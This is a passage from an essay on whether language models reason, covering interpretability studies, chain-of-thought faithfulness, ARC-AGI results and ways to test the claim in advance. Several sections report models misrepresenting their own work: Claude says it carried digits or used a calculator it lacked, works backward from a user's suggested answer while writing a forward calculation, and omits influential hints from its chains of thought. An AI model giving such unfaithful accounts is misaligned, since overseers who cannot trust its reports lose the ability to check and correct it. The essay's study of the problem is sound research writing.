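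Ben's stricter demand was for a single method that works for all arguments of the same form. Gurnee and colleagues partly tested this by making the same internal swap, such as China for France, on prompts that asked for different things, including the country's capital, language and continent. If the model has one representation of the country that all these questions use, every answer should change to suit China. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, this happened in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. It worked best for countries and badly for numbers. Some inner steps are therefore general, but this is well short of the single method Ben demanded.

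Where a swap failed, the model may have reached its answer by a shortcut, or the tool may have missed the relevant step, since it can only find concepts that correspond to a single token. The 70% figure therefore isn't an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 reasons.

The researchers then suppressed the ten most active unspoken words at each position in the text. At the strongest setting, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but it remained about as good at judging whether a review was positive or a sentence was grammatical. So the two-step answers depended on something that many simpler language tasks hardly needed.

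Anthropic was studying its own models, which is a reason for caution. However, Nanda, who now leads a team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model (one that anyone can download). His replication appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

Models can also store both facts and fail to connect them. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) attributes such failures to a mismatch between the layers where a model represents the intermediate result and the layers where it reasons with that result. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) describes an experiment in which other researchers copied activity from a late layer back into an earlier one, which corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. Such failures are evidence against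 reliable performance, but the repair suggests that the models had most of what they needed to answer correctly.

### Adding one way and describing another

Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by a method that schools don't teach. Lindsey and colleagues found that it split the problem between two routes. One estimated that the sum was somewhere near 92. The other used a memorised table to work out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

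The pieces of this mechanism are more general than the phrase "patchwork of heuristics" suggests, though deniers can fairly call it that. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when Claude read a table of astronomical measurements and had to predict when the next one would end, and when it had to work out the year of publication in a journal citation from the volume number. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, Claude's predicted year of publication changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if Claude was adding.

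An unusual method can still count as reasoning in the performance sense. Claude's method of addition also fits a modest process sense, because its partial results combine to give the sum. But the method is evidence against the claim that Claude adds as people do on paper.

The researchers then asked Claude how it got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They found no sign that it had done so. They think Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a different process.

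People also give false accounts of how they reached a decision. In their comments on Gurnee and colleagues' paper, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache compare Claude's account with choice blindness. In the original experiment, Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Many people didn't notice the switch and gave reasons anyway, which psychologists call confabulation. These people had made their choice by some process, but their explanations couldn't have described it, because they were explaining a choice they hadn't made.

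So an unfaithful report doesn't show whether a system reasoned, since one that guessed could make up the same explanation as one that reasoned. Claude's claim that it carried the 1 should leave Ann's and Ben's odds that it reasoned in the process sense roughly unchanged. An unfaithful report matters more on an account like Brandom's, where giving and defending one's reasons is part of reasoning, although people who confabulate would also do badly by that standard.

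The comparison has a limit. According to Dehaene and colleagues, people have genuine introspection, but mostly for slow computations they carry out one step at a time. Most people can explain how they did a long multiplication, for example, but not how they recognise a face. A chain of thought is also slow and step by step, so it ought to be more faithful than a model's explanation of how it added 36 and 59.

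### What chains of thought leave out

Researchers often test faithfulness by giving a model a question with a hint that points to a particular answer. They select the cases in which the model follows the hint, then check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic did this with reasoning models in 2025. According to Brauer and colleagues' summary, the share of these cases in which the chain of thought revealed that the model had used the hint was often below 20%, though it was much higher in some settings.

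*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with misleading hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion. In 10,506 cases, a model chose the wrong answer the hint suggested. The final answer didn't mention the hint in more than half of these cases, but the chain of thought often did. Only 11.8% of cases had no mention in either place.

That is a much better result for chains of thought than Chen's, but such percentages depend heavily on who or what does the scoring. *Lie to Me* (2026) scored one set of hint experiments with two automatic methods, which rated 69.7% and 82.6% of the cases faithful.

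Lindsey and colleagues were able to check some of Claude's chains of thought against its internal computation. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, its features indicated that it computed the square root of 64, as its written steps implied. Claude couldn't compute the cosine of 23,423, but it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the researchers saw no sign of a real calculation.

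In a third case, Claude had to multiply that cosine by 5, and the user said he had got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, but its features showed that it had started from the user's answer and divided by 5. When the researchers changed the user's answer, Claude's chain of thought changed to reach the new one. Dividing 4 by 5 to find the number that would give the user's answer is still an inference, so Claude reasoned in the modest process sense, even though its chain of thought was thoroughly unfaithful to what it was doing.

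### Do the written steps do any work?

A chain of thought can also contain steps that have no effect on the answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured this by slightly changing the numbers in one step and asking the model to answer immediately after it. They compared the probability of the model's original final answer with and without the change. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. A step's score is the average size of the two differences:

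$$\text{score} = \frac{|d_{\text{intact}}| + |d_{\text{changed}}|}{2}$$

Suppose that changing a step lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.97 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.40 to 0.10 when they aren't. The step scores (0.01 + 0.30)/2 = 0.155. It is nearly redundant when the earlier steps are intact, but the model can use it when they aren't. Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less.

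On a benchmark of competition mathematics, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, as were about 35% of those by Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% of those by Nemotron3-Super-120B. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps in Nemotron's chains preserved most of its accuracy. The researchers also trained a smaller Nemotron model on shortened chains. It then used 488 tokens per problem instead of 732, with the same accuracy of 88%. (They call this a reduction of 66%, but 488 is about two thirds *of* 732, so the reduction is a third.)

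Some redundant lines are to be expected, since a person who checks a correct sum also writes lines that don't change the result. But the models didn't use some of the checks they wrote. In one example, the researchers put errors into the earlier steps and left a correct check in place, and the model ignored the check and gave a wrong answer. This is a problem for Kempt and Lavie, who count self-correction among their reasons for saying that reasoning models reason. Ann can't cite a line such as "let me verify this" as evidence unless she shows that it affected the answer.

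According to Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati's laboratory found in 2025 that training a model on incorrect or irrelevant reasoning chains instead of correct ones did not make it worse at a formal reasoning task. Even models trained only on correct chains sometimes wrote an invalid chain followed by the right answer. For that task, the validity of the written steps is poor evidence of how the model found its answer.

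A chain of thought doesn't even have to consist of words. In 2024, researchers at New York University trained small transformers to do better on some problems by writing rows of dots before answering. Brauer and colleagues found the same effect in two large open-weight models that nobody had trained to use dots. One of their problems was of this kind:

> If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79?

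(Here "ab" and "da" are names of single variables.) DeepSeek V3 solved 31% of such problems when it had to answer immediately, and 61% when the researchers put dots between the question and the answer. Kimi K2 improved from 18% to 36%.

Brauer and colleagues found intermediate results in models' activations at the dots. People sometimes cite the dots as evidence that models don't reason, because dots have no content. With an LLM's help in reading the activations, Brauer and colleagues recovered the intermediate results in 82% to 94% of cases, depending on the model and task. They also copied the activity at the dots from one system of equations into another with the same arithmetic but a different intermediate value. This changed the model's answer about 35% of the time. In only 6% of cases, the model gave exactly the answer that the copied value required, but that answer rose from about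 236th place to 15th in the model's ranking of possible answers.

When the models gave wrong answers to problems that required adding two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, their activations contained both numbers but not the sum, so they had retrieved the facts but failed to add them. The dots are therefore evidence against treating the visible text as a record of the reasoning, and they support the claim that the models reason in the process sense on these problems.

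In other cases, the words a model writes do matter. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted thoughts into models' chains of thought, such as that the model should avoid naming Einstein because pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name. The inserted thoughts affected the answers, but the models didn't report this. In Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, suppressing the unspoken words harmed Sonnet 4.5's school arithmetic much less when the model could write out its working. They think it was writing down what it would otherwise have had to hold internally.

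### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati has a hypothesis that would explain why the content of a chain of thought often matters so little. He told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training data, which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to the former. He compares the intermediate text to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory. On this view, the words needn't describe a line of thought, as long as they make a useful continuation more likely. He also doubts that an LLM would describe its reasoning before giving a solution, because describing the reasoning is much harder than guessing the solution.

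The hypothesis fits the corrupted chains and many of the decorative steps. It could also explain why the models have improved so much at mathematics and programming. When developers reward answers that are verified as correct, a model can learn what successful steps look like without learning a general method.

The findings about inner steps are harder to reconcile with Kambhampati's retrieval account. A model can't retrieve the value of "da" from a system of equations that someone has just made up. Kambhampati could reply that the model retrieves a pattern for solving such equations and fills in the numbers. But if it fills them in correctly, and each result depends on the one before, it is doing what the modest process sense of reasoning requires. Claude did have to recall where Dallas is and what the capital of Texas is to answer the Dallas question. But using the first fact to select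 the second is a step in an inference, and people also rely on memory to answer the question.

Kambhampati may still be right about long chains of thought. The evidence against him comes from short problems, most of which the models solved without writing anything meaningful. A model could take two genuine internal steps to reach the answer "Austin" and still produce ten pages of mathematics mainly by approximate retrieval. To test that, he would have to specify what approximate retrieval can't do, because if it could solve any new problem by any sequence of steps, it would no longer be an alternative to reasoning.

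### How little anyone has traced

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, and even in those they think they found only a small fraction of what was going on. Their examples show that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes takes inner steps, but not how often. For the other three quarters of the prompts, anyone who claims without other evidence that the model reasoned, or that it didn't, is arguing from ignorance.

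The tools are also open to dispute. Barez and colleagues list problems with one popular method for finding features, including that it can give different features when researchers retrain it from a different random starting point. They also cite recent calls for the field to make falsifiable, reproducible claims. Lindsey and colleagues admit that their method guarantees some of the effects they measured inside the network, so they give most weight to changes in what Claude says, such as "Sacramento".

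Measures of faithfulness have similar problems. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that researchers' standards for a "truly" faithful chain of thought are tied to particular tasks and may not generalise. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (November 2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some, but they test in different ways. Outsiders can also run tests, as Mayne and colleagues have on 18 frontier models.

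OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their reasoning models' raw chains of thought, so many detailed studies use open-weight models, which may work differently. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that people could "just go and look at" the chain of thought behind the unit distance proof, but the published version is abridged, and nobody outside OpenAI can change a step in it and see whether the proof changes.

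The inner steps that researchers have traced are those models use to answer questions about state capitals and spiders' legs, and to do short sums. Nobody seems to have published a comparable account of how a model found even one important step in a new proof. People who say that the same kind of process produced the proofs are extrapolating from two or three steps to thousands, but there is no traced evidence of a different kind of process either.

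## What test could both sides accept in advance?

Suppose researchers trace how a model found the crucial step in a new proof. Ann could say the trace shows what she means by reasoning, and Ben could say it shows what he means by completing a pattern. Neither would have risked being wrong, because neither said beforehand what the trace would have to look like.

### Why the order matters

Suppose there are ten independent tests, each of which a reasoner would pass 90% of the time and a non-reasoner 10% of the time. If Ben picks one test beforehand and the model fails it, the odds that it reasons fall to a ninth of what they were. If he instead waits for all ten results and then calls one the model failed decisive, learning that he found a failure should lower the odds by only about a third. Even a reasoner would fail at least one test 65% of the time, since $1-0.9^{10}\approx 0.65$, and a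 non-reasoner nearly always would. Ann can cheat in the same way, because a non-reasoner has a 65% chance of passing at least one test, which she can then call decisive.

Ann and Ben can avoid this without agreeing on prior odds. They only need to agree on a test and on how likely each kind of system is to pass it. Suppose they settle on 80% for a reasoner and 10% for a non-reasoner. A pass then multiplies the odds by 8, and a failure multiplies them by 0.20/0.90, or about 0.22:

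| | Odds before the test | If the model passes | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | 4:1 (80%) | 32:1 (97%) | 0.9:1 (47%) |
| **Ben** | 1:4 (20%) | 2:1 (67%) | 1:18 (5%) |

Either result would move one of them across 50% confidence. But if the model passes and Ben only then says that a non-reasoner would have passed 70% of the time, the likelihood ratio drops from 8 to about 1.1, and he can keep nearly the same confidence as before.

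### Learning or moving the goalposts

Ben may be right about the 70%, though. Sometimes a result does show that a test was bad. Before IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, it was hard to imagine that brute-force search could do it. Those who then stopped treating chess as a test of human-like thought had learned that playing it well didn't require such thought. People often complain that sceptics move the goalposts, and Gilestro cites the computer scientist Larry Tesler's version, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", but that complaint doesn't fit cases like this one.

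One sign that people who reject an old test have learned something is that they have evidence it was flawed, beyond the fact that a machine passed it. Deep Blue's programmers could describe the search that chose its moves. When researchers removed the telltale words from BERT's questions, its score fell to chance. Someone who argues only that the test can't require reasoning because a machine passed it has no such evidence.

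Another sign is that the person admits a mistake. If Ben said that only a reasoner could pass the test and a model then passes it, he was wrong about either the model or the test, and he should say which. He should also say what the old result did establish.

Gilestro accepts that revising a single benchmark can be reasonable. He objects only to a pattern of such revisions, which he thinks Floridi's case shows. In 2023, Floridi supported his verdict partly by citing LLMs' failures at simple mathematics and in the Turing test. Models have since overcome much of this, and according to Gilestro, Floridi shifted his argument to their mechanism but kept the same verdict. Floridi could fairly say that the Turing test turned out to reward slang. But if the early failures were evidence for his verdict, he should be at least a little less confident now that they are gone.

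### A question for each side

In the concession test, Gilestro asks sceptics to imagine that LLMs keep improving as they have over the past five years, until they match or exceed human experts at mathematics, at predicting their own performance and at problems unlike their training data. Gilestro then asks at what point the sceptics would concede that this is no longer mimicry.

The test has to meet the same three constraints as a defence of Floridi's argument. It must be operational, which rules out "genuine understanding" as a criterion. It must hold people and machines to the same standard, so it can't require more than human performance. And the sceptic must specify it in advance and promise to change the verdict if a system passes.

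Ben could agree to concede that a model reasons about conditionals, in the modest process sense, on two conditions. It must solve as many new twenty-building puzzles as people do with pen and paper, and disabling the parts it uses for the flag puzzle must also ruin its answers about squirgles. Nobody can disable parts of a person's brain for a test, but the consistency constraint only requires Ben to accept the same kind of evidence about people if he had it, for instance from stroke patients.

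Gilestro puts his question only to sceptics. The matching question for affirmers would be:

> In recent years, models have solved hard problems but missed easier ones, written checks of their own work and then ignored them, and succeeded by shortcuts that break when the problem changes. If they keep failing in these ways, which result would make you withdraw the claim that this system reasons?

The same constraints apply to Ann. "It can reason, but nobody has found the right prompt" is not operational, because no number of failures could refute it. To be consistent, she can't excuse a failure that she would treat as proof of confusion in a person, but she needn't withdraw her claim over mistakes that most people make. She also has to settle the prompts, tools and number of attempts beforehand, because they are easy to blame for a failure afterwards.

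Ann might agree to withdraw her claim about conditionals if the model gets fewer than 60 of 100 new puzzles right, when most people given the same puzzles get at least 90. She might also agree to withdraw the claim in its process sense if changing the model's intermediate results hardly ever changes its answers, provided the same technique works on other tasks.

Some prominent people who say that neural networks reason have not named such a test. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, said of artificial general intelligence (AGI), "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang of the chip maker NVIDIA said that it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold. AGI is a broader claim than reasoning, but the same information is missing.

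### ARC-AGI, a test announced in advance

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than how well it performs a task it has practised. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains that every puzzle was unique, so that memorised answers would be useless, and had too few examples for ordinary statistical learning.

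The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has since released two more versions. The scores below come from different competitions and hidden test sets, so they show the trend and are not exactly comparable:

| Version | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| **ARC-AGI-1** (2019) | About 20% (2020) | 55.5% in the 2024 competition, then 87.5% for OpenAI's o3 with a very large computing budget |
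| **ARC-AGI-2** (March 2025) | 24% in the 2025 competition | 91.25% in the 2026 competition |
| **ARC-AGI-3** (March 2026) | Below 1% | 81.2% with the foundation's standard software, 100% with a developer's own |

ARC Prize (2024) reported the 55.5% score, up from 33% when that year's competition began. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the latest scores, which the foundation released on 4 December.

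Chollet had long argued that LLMs mainly memorise and retrieve. After models that write a chain of thought began to solve his puzzles, the foundation conceded in its paper on ARC-AGI-3 that these models show "non-zero fluid intelligence" and that "modern-day models excel at reasoning". The concession doesn't cover base models, which still do badly on ARC-AGI-1. The foundation also doesn't concede that any model has reached AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

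The second version kept the grids, but its puzzles required more steps, so people took about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30. The foundation tried the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure they were solvable. This revision was justified because it tested how far the new ability went without withdrawing credit for the old result.

The foundation also cited a fault in the earlier versions as a reason for making the third. The files represent colours as numbers, and Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, although the prompt hadn't mentioned ARC or its colours. The foundation thinks that developers, on purpose or not, had trained models on huge numbers of similar puzzles. That is a good reason to make a new test, but it doesn't prove that models earned their old scores without reasoning. A student who knows the format of an exam may still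 have worked out the answers. Researchers could scramble the colour code and check whether scores fall, which would help to show how much the familiarity mattered.

Other results also make it hard to say what a high score on ARC-AGI-2 measures. According to Faisal, a tiny model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, so a narrow method may solve a fair number of the puzzles. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the same leaderboard. Several agents built on one LLM write and test programs that transform the grids, and another agent inspects and revises the results. Any claim that the system reasons is therefore about all of these parts together, rather than the LLM alone.

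### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has a few possible actions, but nobody explains the rules or the goal. A score of 100% means finishing every level in no more moves than a human baseline. The foundation said in advance that a system would beat the test by matching human efficiency, on average, in private games it had not seen before.

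Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score by July was 7.78%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI (2026) then said in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that it had been puzzled by Sol's low scores and had rerun the model with a different harness, which is the software around the model. The scores tripled with this harness, which kept the model's earlier reasoning available and condensed long histories.

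Here an affirmer changed the conditions after a bad result, so the change deserves the same scrutiny as a sceptic's new criterion. OpenAI did identify a plausible fault, and showed that fixing it changed the result. The standard harness keeps only the notes a model chooses to carry forward, whereas people who play the games remember what they were thinking. I think the change was fair, as long as the resulting claim is about the model with that harness.

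In September, the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning. Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many people compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness and should be compared with Astra's 62.7%. But Constantin's title overstates the harness's role, because similar settings had only tripled Sol's scores and left them far below Astra's.

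With the better harness, models have essentially met the standard the foundation set, at least on the semi-private games it used. The foundation still doesn't call Astra an AGI, but it hasn't changed its standard, because it had defined AGI separately and more broadly before the result.

Its description of the gap between AI and AGI as "definitionally a moving target" is more worrying, because someone who can always add another version can never lose. Chollet did suggest an end point in December 2024, when he wrote that people would know AGI had arrived once nobody could make tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. The next version, planned for early 2027, is supposed to test whether systems can invent new ideas. If untrained people can't do its tasks, it will no longer fit that end point or Gilestro's consistency constraint.

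### A sceptic's bet

At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus, one of the best-known critics of LLMs, also made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and the two agreed to let a panel of judges decide how many AI could do by then. The tasks include reliably answering questions about a new novel, turning arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do at least eight, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't.

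At those odds, Brundage needs a 10/11 chance of winning, or about 91%, to break even. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him 17% in early 2025. The bet is still open. In September, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that as far as he knew, no AI had yet done any of the ten tasks. The Lean proofs that AI systems have produced since then make the task about proofs look much closer to done, but it requires handling arbitrary proofs, which is difficult.

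Marcus called Astra's ARC-AGI result impressive but not proof of AGI, and said the key question was how robust its ability was. He had published his list almost two years earlier, so nobody can accuse him of inventing a new standard to avoid conceding.

However, the list would make a poor concession test for reasoning, because almost everyone who reasons would fail it. Three of the tasks call for prize-winning books, screenplays or discoveries, and a system must complete at least one of these to reach eight. Marcus and Brundage took their criteria partly from an essay about matching leading humans, so the high bar was deliberate. Marcus also hasn't promised to say that LLMs reason if he loses.

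### Grades instead of a verdict

A bet has to end in a win or a loss, but evidence can also come in grades. Astronomers face a similar problem with claims of life on other planets, where an exciting first signal often turns out to have a dull explanation. James Green, then NASA's chief scientist, and colleagues (2021) proposed a seven-level scale in *Call for a framework for reporting evidence for life beyond Earth*. Each level below has a possible counterpart for reasoning:

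| Level | Life beyond Earth | Reasoning in a model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect a signal that life is known to produce | Observe a correct answer to a problem that people solve by reasoning |
| 2 | Rule out contamination | Rule out contamination from the training data |
| 3 | Show that life could produce the signal in that environment | Show that a network with these layers and tokens could make the inference |
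| 4 | Rule out all known non-biological sources there | Rule out all known shortcuts |
| 5 | Find an independent second sign of life | Find independent evidence, such as inner steps that change the answer as they should |
| 6 | Rule out alternatives proposed after the announcement | Rule out shortcuts that critics proposed after the announcement |
| 7 | Confirm predicted biological behaviour by independent observation | Have other teams correctly predict which new problems the model will solve and which it will fail |

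The sixth level is the most useful one here because it treats it as normal that critics will think of new explanations after seeing the result. Researchers can test a critic's explanation if it names a specific shortcut, but not if it says only that "it must be some shortcut." The philosopher Peter Vickers and colleagues (2023) object in *Confidence of Life Detection* that scientists can't rule out explanations nobody has thought of yet. That problem is at least as bad for LLMs, since people have studied them for only a few years.

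A claim may also meet a later level before an earlier one. The swap that made Claude answer "Sacramento" is evidence of the fifth kind, even though facts about Texas are certainly in the training data. It would therefore be better to report which levels a claim has met than to give it a single number. People who say that networks reason would also have to say which sense of "reasons" they mean, because someone who claims only reliable performance doesn't need evidence about inner steps.

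### Trusting a result and trusting a process

How many of these levels matter depends on what people want to do with the answer. If a model writes a proof and Lean accepts it, mathematicians can use the theorem without knowing how the model found the proof. Ann and Ben could easily agree in advance to use Lean's check as their test. Someone who only needs the theorem can skip Mossel's disclosure requirements, which matter to people studying the discovery.

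Melanie Mitchell makes a similar point to Quanta Magazine about AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures. Nobody knows which statistical associations it relies on, but they seem to work. Relying on such a program makes sense when someone can check the results.

Counting correct answers works less well as a test where nobody can check the answers. Mitchell says that people want "the right answer for the right reason" so that they can trust these systems, and not only in fields with checkable answers. Suppose an engineering firm has two models that each got 990 of 1,000 wiring plans for ordinary houses right. One calculates the load on each circuit, while the other copies the plan of the most similar house in its training data. The firm can't tell them apart by testing them on more houses, but for a theatre with unusual lighting, the first model may get the wiring right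 and the second may produce a plan that causes a fire.

A long record can still be enough when the new cases resemble the old ones. People took aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked. The firm could rely on either model if it wires only ordinary houses and can accept ten bad plans in a thousand, given the consequences of a mistake.

The right reason can also be one that humans don't use. Claude's two-track method of adding 36 and 59 would count if it worked for all the sums someone needed. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told *Quanta* that people want a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not they call this reasoning. Even a model with the right method can make a mistake in a long calculation, so the firm should still have someone check the plan for the theatre.
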